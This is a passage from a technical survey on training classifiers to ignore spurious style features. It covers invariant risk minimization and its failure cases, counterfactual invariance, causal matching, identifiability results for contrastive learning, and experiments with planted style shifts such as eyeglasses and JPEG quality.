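|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM removed most but not all of the reliance on colour, since the network trained on grey digits did six points better on the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had extreme scores to estimate how the environments differ at those scores.

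### How many environments the linear case needs

The coloured digits have two training environments and only one style feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all others if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation. With $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that means more than 100 environments, though they do not prove that this many are necessary.

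Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and content $c$ and style $s$ follow normal distributions whose means depend on it:

$$c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(c, s)$$

The content mean $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while the style mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The trainer has unlimited images from each of $E$ environments, so a failure cannot be due to a shortage of images.

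If $f$ is linear and style has $d_s$ dimensions, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores style if and only if $E > d_s$. This holds except in degenerate cases, such as two environments with identical style. With $d_s$ environments or fewer, some representation that uses style also satisfies the constraint and has lower loss than the best content-only classifier, so the best IRM solution uses style.

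For example, let brightness and colour be two style features with variance 1. For the positive class, their means are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in another, with opposite signs for the negative class. The best weight on brightness alone is 2 in the first environment and 6 in the second, so brightness alone violates the constraint. The sum of the two features has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 4 in both and IRM's constraint does not exclude it. Adding a third environment with means $-1$ and 2 does exclude the sum, because its best weight there is 1. No other combination of brightness and colour satisfies the constraint in all three environments.

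In general, a style direction $p$ goes undetected if $p \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation in $d_s$ unknowns, so such a direction usually exists when there are at most $d_s$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in this case, a classifier that uses only style can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best content-only classifier in every environment where the undetected style direction separates the classes better than content does.

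*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated examples of the same ambiguity. With two environments, two sets of features both look invariant, and adding a third environment rules one out. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) tries to resolve the ambiguity by assuming that content varies less than style within each class. That assumption is doubtful for many shortcuts. For example, a hospital's metal token looks the same on every X-ray, but the appearance of pneumonia varies.

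Separating content from style depends on how the environments differ as well as how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for environments that differ only in how style shifts with the label, that no amount of data can separate the two if these shifts are the same in every environment. When style varies in a restricted way, fewer environments may suffice than the general condition requires. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that invariance does not single out the variables that directly cause the label. Adding other variables to these causes leaves the set invariant, as long as none of them is an effect of the label. The causes are the smallest such set, and identifying even this set requires two further conditions on the environments.

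### Why the nonlinear case can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a nonlinear representation, but could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that nearly satisfies the penalty and still fails, which shows that a new environment does not always do this.

When style has many dimensions, nearly all the style values of one environment lie at about the same distance from their mean, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of them. The constructed classifier has such a ball around the style mean of each class in each training environment. It uses only content when an input's style falls inside one of these balls, and otherwise makes the same predictions as a classifier trained the ordinary way, which also uses style.

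The difference hardly shows in the training data. With 100 style dimensions and balls whose squared radius is twice the typical squared distance, at most about 4 training images in a million fall outside the balls. The penalty is therefore tiny, and the classifier gains from using style on those few images. If a later environment's style mean is far enough from all the training means, almost all of its images fall outside the balls. If style is also reversed strongly enough there, the classifier's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term that shrinks as the new environment's distance from the training means grows.

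The result also covers several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises the variance of the loss across environments. It proves that a bad solution exists but does not show that gradient training finds it, and the network in the coloured-digits experiment evidently did not learn it. Still, a deep network with a low penalty on the training environments may rely on style in other environments.

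### What pairs and environments cost

Suppose style varies in 50 independent directions and each hospital is one environment. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the trainer needs 51 hospitals, because each one adds only one equation, however many images it contains. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's linear theorem, each pair of images rules out one style direction, so 50 pairs can be enough to find all 50, even if every image comes from the same hospital, provided that the style differences within pairs cover all 50 directions.

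Pairs take more work per image to collect, because someone has to photograph the same object twice under different conditions or track patients across visits. Only pairs made by altering a copy of an image take almost no work.

Environment labels often exist already, but each additional environment requires data from another hospital or camera. Where environments were not recorded, someone has to define them, which takes prior knowledge and considerable effort, as Li, Pu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariant Representation via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features from Images*. Splitting one dataset is not an easy substitute, because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, random pieces all have the same distribution and pieces chosen by some arbitrary variable may introduce new spurious correlations.

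### Counterfactual invariance

A trainer may also know the style feature itself, such as the JPEG quality of every image. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study what this allows. They call a classifier $f$ counterfactually invariant to a style feature $S$ if changing $S$ alone would never change the prediction:

$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

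$X(s)$ is the image as it would have been with style $s$. A trainer who has only one version of each image cannot directly test whether the definition holds, but can use ordinary data to test a statistical independence that the definition implies. Which independence it implies depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label.

In a set of 200 photographs, 100 show glasses and 100 do not, and 80 of those with glasses are low in quality, compared with 20 of those without. The presence of glasses determines how the photograph looks, so the label causes the image. A perfect detector predicts "glasses" for 80% of the low-quality photographs and 20% of the others. Its predictions correlate with quality even though quality never influences them, so a penalty on that correlation would penalize it despite its perfect accuracy. But among photographs with the same label, its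 predictions do not depend on quality. The right requirement is therefore that predictions be independent of quality given the label, $f(X) \perp S \mid Y$.

For the opposite direction, Veitch and colleagues use product reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The style feature is the review's tone, positive or negative. Suppose book reviewers are more positive and book buyers give more helpful votes. Positive reviews then get more helpful votes even if tone has no effect on voting. If the quality of the writing is unrelated to tone, a classifier that uses only quality satisfies $f(X) \perp S$, but it need not satisfy independence given the label. Among reviews with many helpful votes, a badly written one is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be positive, which makes quality and tone correlated within that group.

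The correlation can also come from selecting the data, for example by keeping only films with many reviews. Independence given the label is then the right requirement even if the text causes the label, as long as the correlation is purely spurious.

Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by penalizing differences between the distributions of predictions for different styles. In one experiment on clothing reviews, where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that these words carried information about the rating. Changing the altered words flipped 1.4% of predictions when the model was trained with the penalty that matches this causal direction, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the mismatched penalty. The latter model also lost much of its accuracy. On unaltered reviews where the label also causes the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions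 more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A classifier could raise some images' scores and lower others' when quality changes, leaving the overall distribution the same. Penalties on pairs avoid this problem because they compare two versions of the same object.

Veitch and colleagues experiment only on text, and their theory is harder to apply to images. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that most image labels come from annotators who look at the picture, so the image causes the label, whereas a biopsy result attached to an X-ray does not come from the image. The rule for annotated pictures would then be $f(X) \perp S$. That rule assumes that content and style are independent in the data, which Veitch and colleagues name as their main limitation. But cows tend to stand on grass, so a penalty on any correlation with grass would discourage the network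 from recognising cows.

### Matching distributions and matching objects

Many methods apply the same idea to environments by requiring the representation to have the same distribution in every environment for images of the same class. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that this fails when the mix of objects within a class differs between environments.

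In the counterexample, the content $c$ is a single number and the label is positive when $c \geq 0$. The network receives $x_1 = c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a style value that is constant within each environment.

| Environment | $\alpha$ | $c$, positive class | $c$, negative class | $x_1$, positive class | $x_1$, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
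| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All values are spread evenly over their ranges. In training, $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both environments, so it meets the requirement, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the test environment, this threshold misses three quarters of the positive class, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. The content, $x_1 - x_2$, would classify every example correctly, but its distribution within each class differs between the training environments. It therefore violates the requirement, and the method would reject it even with more data.

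Mahajan and colleagues propose comparing objects instead of distributions. They extend Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's causal model so that some objects can be more common in some environments, and penalise the distance between the representations of the same object in different environments:

$$\min_{h,\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(h \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{(j,k)\ \text{same object}} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j), \Phi(x_k)\big)$$

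In the counterexample, an object with $c = 1$ has $x_1 = 2$ in one environment and $x_1 = 3$ in the other, so the penalty rules out $x_1$ but not $x_1 - x_2$, which is 1 in both. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, for some value of $\lambda$, minimising this loss with unlimited data in each environment gives the best classifier based on content, provided that the object and environment together do not determine any style feature. They also prove that the data cannot uniquely determine the content features, so the guarantee covers the predictions but not the exact representation.

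The repair requires pairs, which a trainer with only environment labels does not have. The team developed MatchDG to estimate them. It first pairs random images of the same class from different environments. It then trains a representation that places paired images close together and images of different classes far apart. At intervals, it replaces each image's partner with the closest image of the same class from another environment. A second stage trains the classifier with the resulting pairs. The method assumes that images of the same class are closer in content than images of different classes.

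Mahajan and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits rotated to several angles, treating each angle as an environment. The table gives percentage accuracy on upright digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees, two angles that did not appear in training.

| Method | Five training angles | Three training angles | Two training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 76.2 | 59.7 |
| IRM | 92.8 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
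| Random pairs from the same class | 93.4 | 78.3 | 63.8 |
| MatchDG | 95.1 | 83.6 | 69.7 |
| True pairs | 96.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 |

With two training angles, guessed pairs gave about half the improvement of true pairs, although only about 29% of MatchDG's guesses were exactly right. IRM did no better than ordinary training. Mahajan and colleagues observed that ordinary training can lower the IRM penalty by itself once the network classifies every training image correctly. When all predictions are correct and confident, a small change in confidence barely affects the loss, whichever features the network uses. The matching penalty remained, because classifying two images correctly does not make their representations equal.

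Guessing pairs worked less well on chest X-rays from three sources, where the researchers had shifted all the healthy training images downwards. With one source as the test set, MatchDG raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.2%, and adding altered copies as true pairs raised it to 64.3%. With another source as the test set, MatchDG reached 59.0%, below both ordinary training (60.9%) and IRM (63.3%).

### Separating style from spurious features without environment labels

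*Invariant Representation Learning via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2025) also does not need environment labels. It uses "style" for the way a picture is made, such as a photograph, cartoon or sketch, and "spurious features" for other objects in the picture, such as the trees around an elephant. Both are style features in the broader sense defined earlier. The paper treats them separately because either can change without the other. For example, two cartoons of elephants may have different backgrounds.

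Li and colleagues' method, IRSS, clusters the training images by their feature statistics and treats each cluster as one style. It trains a second network to predict an image's cluster from the main network's features, and trains the main network to produce features that prevent this. IRSS then clusters the images again by these new features, treats the clusters as environments and applies an IRM penalty. It outperformed earlier methods in the researchers' own experiments on standard datasets.

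Mahajan and colleagues' argument applies to the step that hides the style, because this step ignores which objects each style contains. If a dataset's sketches show mostly horses and its photographs mostly dogs, features that recognise horses also reveal the style, so the training discourages them. The guessed environments may also be unsuitable. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of work on spurious correlations, cites two criteria for such groupings: they must expose the spurious correlation and have balanced labels. Clusters of a network's own features may meet neither, because if the network already separates horses from dogs, one cluster may contain the horses and another the dogs.

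## What theory proves about recovering content from pairs of views

The guarantees so far concern a classifier's predictions, and training always uses labels. A more ambitious goal is to learn, from unlabelled images, an encoder that extracts the content itself, so that any classifier built on it ignores style. Single images do not contain enough information for this, but pairs of views of the same scene do, under certain assumptions.

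### Why single images are not enough

Suppose each image depends on two independent factors, an object's size $a$ and its brightness $b$, both with a standard normal distribution. Then $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and standard normal. A renderer that takes $u$ and $v$, converts them back to $a$ and $b$ and draws the picture produces exactly the same collection of images. No number of images can therefore show which pair of factors is the real one, even though an encoder that outputs $u$ and $v$ mixes size with brightness.

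*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. Any set of two or more independent factors with a density has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. The factors need not be normal, because one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate as above and convert back. An encoder that separates one set perfectly must mix the other, and the images fit both sets equally well. Similar results already existed for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture.

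The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating images, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have extra structure that favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six popular methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each method. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

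### The two-view model

A second image of the same object at a different brightness lets us choose between the two descriptions. Size stays the same across the pair, but $u$ and $v$ both change, so only the description that uses size has a factor the views share.

von Kügelgen and colleagues build a general model on this idea. An image comes from $n_c$ content numbers $c$ and $n_s$ style numbers $s$ through a smooth, invertible function $f$. The second view has the same content but a partly new style:

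$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

For each pair, a random subset of the style numbers changes and the rest stay the same. This fits common practice, since a colour change does not move the object. The factors may depend on each other, which most earlier work on recovering latent factors did not allow.

The goal is block-identifiability. An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if the content part of its output satisfies

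$$\hat{c} = h(c) \quad \text{for some invertible function } h$$

The output keeps all of the content because $h$ is invertible, and it contains nothing about style beyond what the content implies because $h$ takes only $c$ as input. But $h$ may mix or distort the content variables. If the content is a position $(c_1, c_2)$, the output $(c_1 + c_2,\, c_1 - c_2)$ satisfies the definition, and so does any smooth invertible distortion of it. The definition therefore specifies which information the representation holds, but not how easily a simple classifier can use it.

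### The three theorems

von Kügelgen and colleagues prove block-identifiability for three kinds of training. All three proofs assume that $f$ and its inverse are smooth and that every combination of factors can occur. They also assume that each style number changes in some pairs, and that its new value can fall anywhere in a small region around the old one.

- **A generative model.** If a model has the structure described above and reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, inverting it block-identifies the content. This may give a theoretical basis for autoencoders trained on groups, but generative models of this kind are hard to scale to complex images.
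- **An invertible encoder.** It is enough to minimise the average squared distance between the content parts of the two outputs, called the alignment loss. Invertibility rules out the trivial solution, an encoder that gives every image the same output. However, it also restricts the network's design, and the leading methods do not use invertible encoders.
- **Any smooth encoder.** The encoder has $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1, and training minimises

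$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\big\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how widely the outputs spread. Its maximum here is 0, which it reaches only when the outputs cover their range evenly.

A small example shows how the two terms of the third loss work together. Let $c$ and $s$ be independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the second view have a newly drawn style.

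| Encoder output | Alignment loss | Entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| $s$ | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| $(c+s)/2$ | 0.042 | −0.193 | 0.235 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 - c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant output aligns perfectly but has no spread, while the style has full spread but differs between the views. Only outputs based on content alone reach zero. $c$ and $1-c$ have the same value because each is an invertible function of the other.

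### How the proof works

The first step in proving the third theorem is to show that some encoder reaches a loss of zero. This encoder replaces the first number in the true content with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases that have the same first number, and so on. Its outputs are spread evenly, so their entropy is 0. They also depend only on content, so both views give the same output. Every other encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also have perfect alignment and an even spread.

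The second step, which all three theorems use, shows that under perfect alignment the output cannot depend on style. Suppose the output depends on some style number at some point. Since the encoder is smooth, the output rises or falls steadily over a short interval around that point, so two different style values in this interval give different outputs. By continuity, the outputs also differ for all nearby values of the other factors. Such pairs occur with positive probability, because the style number sometimes changes and can take any nearby value. The average distance between the two outputs is then greater than zero, which contradicts perfect alignment.

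The last step shows that no content is lost. In the first two theorems, this follows because the model or encoder is invertible. In the third, it follows because the outputs are spread evenly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite an earlier result that a smooth function cannot give two different contents the same output if it turns the content's distribution into a uniform one of the same dimension.

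### The link to contrastive learning

Contrastive learning is a widely used way to train encoders without labels. For a batch of $K$ images, the trainer makes two altered copies of each, with outputs $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and minimises the InfoNCE loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator rewards alignment, meaning similar outputs for two copies of the same image. The denominator penalises similarity to the outputs for other images, which spreads the outputs out. As the number of other images grows, the denominator becomes an estimate of the entropy, and the loss approaches the one in the third theorem.

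Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that this explains why SimCLR, a contrastive method that alters images by cropping and colour distortion, learns representations that work well for classification. These alterations leave the object's class unchanged, so the class is part of the content. The explanation holds for unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss. It is an open question whether it extends to methods such as BYOL and SimSiam, which rely on the design of the network to avoid giving every image the same representation.

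### The simulation and the number of content factors

von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the third theorem on artificial data with five content numbers, five style numbers and a small random network as $f$. They trained an encoder with five outputs by contrastive learning, then tried to predict the true factors from these outputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

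| Chance that each style number changes | Dependence between factors | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | The same, and style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content in every case. In the third row, content and style are independent, so a representation of content alone could not predict style. The style score of 0.37 therefore indicates that the representation also contains some style information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, since the correlated content numbers take up fewer than five effective dimensions and leave room for style. In the last row, the average style is a linear function of the content, so even a perfect representation of content predicts style well. The style score of 0.80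 may reflect both this dependence and extra style information in the representation, but the experiment does not separate the two.

Spare capacity is a problem because the theorems assume that the trainer knows $n_c$. In the small example above, suppose the encoder has two outputs but there is still only one content number. If both outputs depend only on $c$, they lie on a curve in the square of possible outputs, and the entropy is $-\infty$. Using the style for the second output adds only 0.167 to the alignment term, so an encoder that includes style has a lower loss. With two content numbers and a single output, the loss can still reach zero, but one smooth output cannot encode both numbers.

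von Kügelgen and colleagues saw both effects when they varied the number of outputs. With too few, the encoder learned a mixture of part of the content, and with too many, it also encoded style. For photographs, nobody knows the right number.

### The Causal3DIdent experiment

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images. Each shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The object's position, rotation and colour depend on other factors. Hares, for example, tend to match the colours around them.

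The team made pairs either by altering the finished image, as people do in practice, or by rendering the scene again with some factors changed, which follows the theory more closely. They then used contrastive learning to train an encoder with eight outputs. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier for the object class and $R^2$ for the other factors.

| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
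|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rendered again with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

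Both views come from a scene with the same object, so the encoder should retain the class in every row. It did so whenever the team rendered the scene again. With small crops alone, accuracy was 0.14, about chance for seven classes, and the encoder kept only the background hue. With large crops, it also kept the object's hue. Once colour distortion made the hues unreliable, the class became easy to read from the representation.

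von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer never does, and the encoder may pick up what stays constant in these new variations instead of the class. Alterations also change several factors together, whereas the theorem requires each pair's changing factors to vary freely around their old values. The object class is also discrete, while the theory covers continuous factors. Another likely reason is that a small crop may miss the object altogether, in which case the two views share little except the background.

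Even the best combination, small crops with colour distortion, kept more than the class, as the representation also predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The encoder can also lose content that the views share. When only the hues changed, the encoder's output predicted the object's position along one axis with an $R^2$ of 0.15, while an earlier layer predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.88. This may help explain why practitioners often discard the last layers after contrastive training.

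The result also depends on the training loss. The team repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, which makes the two outputs agree while removing correlations between different output numbers. With small crops, colour distortion and one setting of the method's penalty, accuracy was 0.81 for the object class, and $R^2$ was still 0.85 for the background hue.

### Content is whatever the views share

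In these theorems, content means the factors that never change between two views. The alterations a trainer chooses therefore determine which factors count as content, whether or not they are relevant to the label. In the crop experiments, the background hue was content by this definition.

A spurious feature can be content in the same way. Suppose a trainer makes pairs from the eyeglasses photographs by cropping and recolouring them. Both copies of a photograph have roughly the same JPEG quality, so quality counts as content and the encoder should keep it. A classifier trained on this representation can then rely on quality, just as it could with the original pixels. The entropy term rewards the encoder for including such a feature, whereas the conditional variance penalty only fails to remove it.

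The opposite mistake is to change something the task depends on. Colour distortion teaches an encoder to ignore colour, which would be harmful if the task were telling ripe fruit from unripe. von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging for this reason.

The strict division between what changes and what stays constant is itself an idealisation. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that practical alterations affect most factors to different degrees. Cropping changes some factors drastically, for instance, while blurring changes sharpness moderately. They model the second view's factors $z^+$ as scattered around those of the first:

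$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \Lambda_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i)^2\Big)$$

The larger $\Lambda_i$ is, the less factor $i$ changes between views, so content factors have large values and style factors have small ones. The AnInfoNCE loss learns these values along with the encoder. It provably recovers all factors, except that those with the same $\Lambda_i$ may remain mixed. The proof requires the factors to be spread evenly over a sphere.

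On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary contrastive training loses, but classification accuracy fell. The learned values rank the factors from content-like to style-like, but for robustness the trainer still has to choose which ones the classifier may use.

### Recovering individual factors

A block-identified representation may contain a spurious factor that the trainer discovers only later. Each output can mix several content factors, so there may be no single output to delete to remove the spurious one. Training on other kinds of pairs can separate the factors from one another.

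Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, give a framework for determining when limited supervision is enough to disentangle the factors that vary between images. They analyse labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that match in some factors, and pairs labelled only by which image has more of a factor. Their experiments confirmed both the guarantees and their limits.

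*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that each factor can be identified separately, up to their order and the scale used for each, from pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others. This avoids the impossibility result for single images. If some pairs share size but not brightness and others share brightness but not size, the mixtures $u$ and $v$ are ruled out, because neither stays constant in either kind of pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such results assume independent factors, any of which may change between views. An object's class does not fit this assumption when both images in every pair show the same object.

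*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) separates content factors by letting them vary slightly. Each training image has a fixed, recorded strength $t$, which controls how much its altered copies vary. For example, shifts could have variance $e^{t}$ horizontally and $e^{2t}$ vertically. At $t = 0$ both variances are 1, so the sum and difference of the two positions are uncorrelated and look like separate factors. At $t = 1$ the variances are 2.72 and 7.39. The sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, then have a covariance of −2.34, which shows that they are mixtures. Smith proves that factors whose variances respond differently to the strength are individually identifiable, while factors with the same response can stay mixed. The proof assumes that each factor follows a normal distribution around its average for that image.

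Smith tested the method on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, by altering horizontal position, vertical position and size. When the strength of the alterations was the same for every image, the average correlation between each learned number and its matching factor was 0.84. With moderate variation in strength, the correlation rose to 0.93, although the whole representation predicted the factors about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.88 with constant strength and 0.85 with moderate variation). With the largest variation, the correlation fell to 0.58. The method requires alterations aimed at known factors, and Smith did not test it on natural images.

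### Several kinds of views and unpaired images

With more than two kinds of views, such as a photograph, an infrared image and a written description of the same scene, different subsets of them may share different factors. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves that the factors shared by each subset of views are block-identifiable. The proof allows shared factors to influence those specific to one view, but not the reverse. It also assumes no causal links between the specific factors of different views. A feature that appears in all photographs but not in the infrared images, such as a watermark, would then not be part of the content the two share.

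Pairs are often unavailable. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask what can be identified using unpaired images from several environments. They assume that content has the same distribution in every environment and that style differs between environments. They then train a generator to reproduce each environment's images from shared content and environment-specific style.

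Matching these distributions is not always enough. According to Timilsina and colleagues' summary of earlier results, one approach requires all factors to be independent and at least $2d_s + 1$ environments, where $d_s$ is the number of style factors. Another requires only two environments but still assumes that content and style are independent. A third allows dependence if each factor affects only limited parts of the image.

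Timilsina and colleagues replace these assumptions with a condition on small changes. If $J_c$ and $J_s$ list how each pixel responds to a small change in each content and style factor, they require

$$J_c^\top J_s = 0$$

This means that content and style change the image in perpendicular directions. For example, suppose style is the brightness of an object on a black background. Moving the object leaves the sum of squared pixel values unchanged, while brightening it changes the image in the direction that increases this sum fastest. The two changes are therefore perpendicular, even if objects on the left tend to be brighter. Enlarging the object also increases the sum, so size and brightness violate the condition.

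They prove that both content and style are then identifiable up to an invertible function, provided that the environments differ enough in style. If the directions are only approximately perpendicular, the theory still guarantees recovery of the content, but the learned style may contain traces of content. A classifier that needs only content therefore depends less on the perpendicular directions than on the assumption that content has the same distribution in every environment. That assumption fails in the counterexample by Mahajan and colleagues, where the mix of objects within a class differs between environments. The approach also still requires knowing the dimensions, because the generator must have the right number of latent factors.

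The experiments tested image generation and translation, not classification under a shift. On AFHQ, a collection of animal faces, Timilsina and colleagues translated images between cats, dogs and wild animals. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the distributions of real and generated images. Lower is better. Their method scored 7.1, compared with 10.5 for the best competing method. On human faces it scored 12.9, compared with 14.3.

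In the AFHQ experiment, the three kinds of animal are the environments. They mainly share the animal's pose, so pose is the content and breed is the style. A program that had to recognise the animal would need the information that this method treats as style.

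## Experiments with a deliberately planted style shift

The theorems on groups cover linear models or small shifts. To test the conditional variance penalty on neural networks, researchers plant a spurious correlation between a style feature and the label in the training images. One test set keeps this correlation, and a second reverses it. If a classifier makes many more errors on the second set, it relies on the planted feature. The researchers then train the same network again with the penalty and compare the two classifiers.

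With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% error. An error well above that after the reversal means the classifier often follows the style even when the content indicates the other class. Some researchers use a balanced second test set, in which every combination of label and style is equally common. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which does not test grouping, plants features that predict the label in 98% to 100% of the training images and then tests on balanced data. A classifier that follows only the planted feature has 50% error on a balanced set but nearly 100% on a reversed one, so reversal makes reliance on the feature easier to detect.

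The main experiments date from 2017 to 2019, although Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen published the journal version in 2021. The networks were small even for that time. The face network had five layers and about 270,000 weights, and it took images of 64 by 48 pixels. Ordinary training and penalised training used the same architecture and both included weight decay, so only the penalty differed. Each error rate below is an average over five training runs.

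### Eyeglasses and image quality

In the eyeglasses experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used 20,000 training photographs. For each photograph with glasses, they drew a JPEG quality setting from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. They left the photographs without glasses unchanged. Ordinary training gave an error of 2% on new photographs with the same pattern and 65% when the pattern was reversed.

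They then grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses, which gave 5,000 grouped examples, counting each pair as one. They did not group the photographs without glasses. With the penalty, the error was 13% before the reversal and 28% after it.

Photographs of one person also differ in pose, lighting and background, so the penalty discourages the network from using any of these. In a second version, the researchers paired 5,000 photographs with recompressed copies, so that each pair differed only in quality. The error after the reversal fell to 13%. The improvement came from the pairing information rather than the extra images. Adding the same copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, because every copy showed glasses at low quality and so repeated the spurious correlation.

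The grouped photographs were all of low quality, mostly between 10 and 50 on the scale. The penalty still made the network rely less on the larger quality difference between these and the unchanged photographs, so its tolerance of small quality differences must have carried over, at least in part, to larger ones.

In a similar experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen brightened photographs of people wearing glasses and darkened the others. With 2,000 grouped examples among 20,000 images, the penalised network had an error of 6% before the reversal and 25% after it. They describe its performance as hardly affected, but its error roughly quadrupled. Pairing each photograph with a copy of itself at a different brightness again worked best, followed by grouping photographs of the same person. Pairing different people who shared a label lost most of the advantage over ordinary training.

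### Stick figures and elephants

The simplest test used 20,000 drawings of stick figures, which the network had to classify as children or adults. Height was the content, since the adults were taller. Movement was the planted style. In the training images, children moved a lot and adults stood nearly still, as they might if most pictures of children came from a playground. Ordinary training gave an error of 3% on test images with this pattern and 41% when the pattern was reversed. With only 50 pairs showing the same figure in slightly different positions, the penalised network had errors of 4% and 9%.

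The results varied widely between runs with 20 pairs, but were about as good with 50 pairs as with 500 or 2,000. This fits the linear theorem, in which the number of pairs needed depends on the number of style directions, not the size of the dataset. But the drawings are a favourable case, because little besides movement varies between two pictures of the same figure.

The third experiment tested whether a network could learn to recognise elephants without relying on their grey colour. The researchers trained it to tell elephants from horses on 1,850 images, including greyscale copies of 250 elephant photographs. In the recoloured test set, the horses were grey and the elephants reddish brown. Ordinary training gave an error of 24% on unaltered photographs and just over 50% on the recoloured ones. When training grouped each greyscale copy with its original, the error was about 30% on both.

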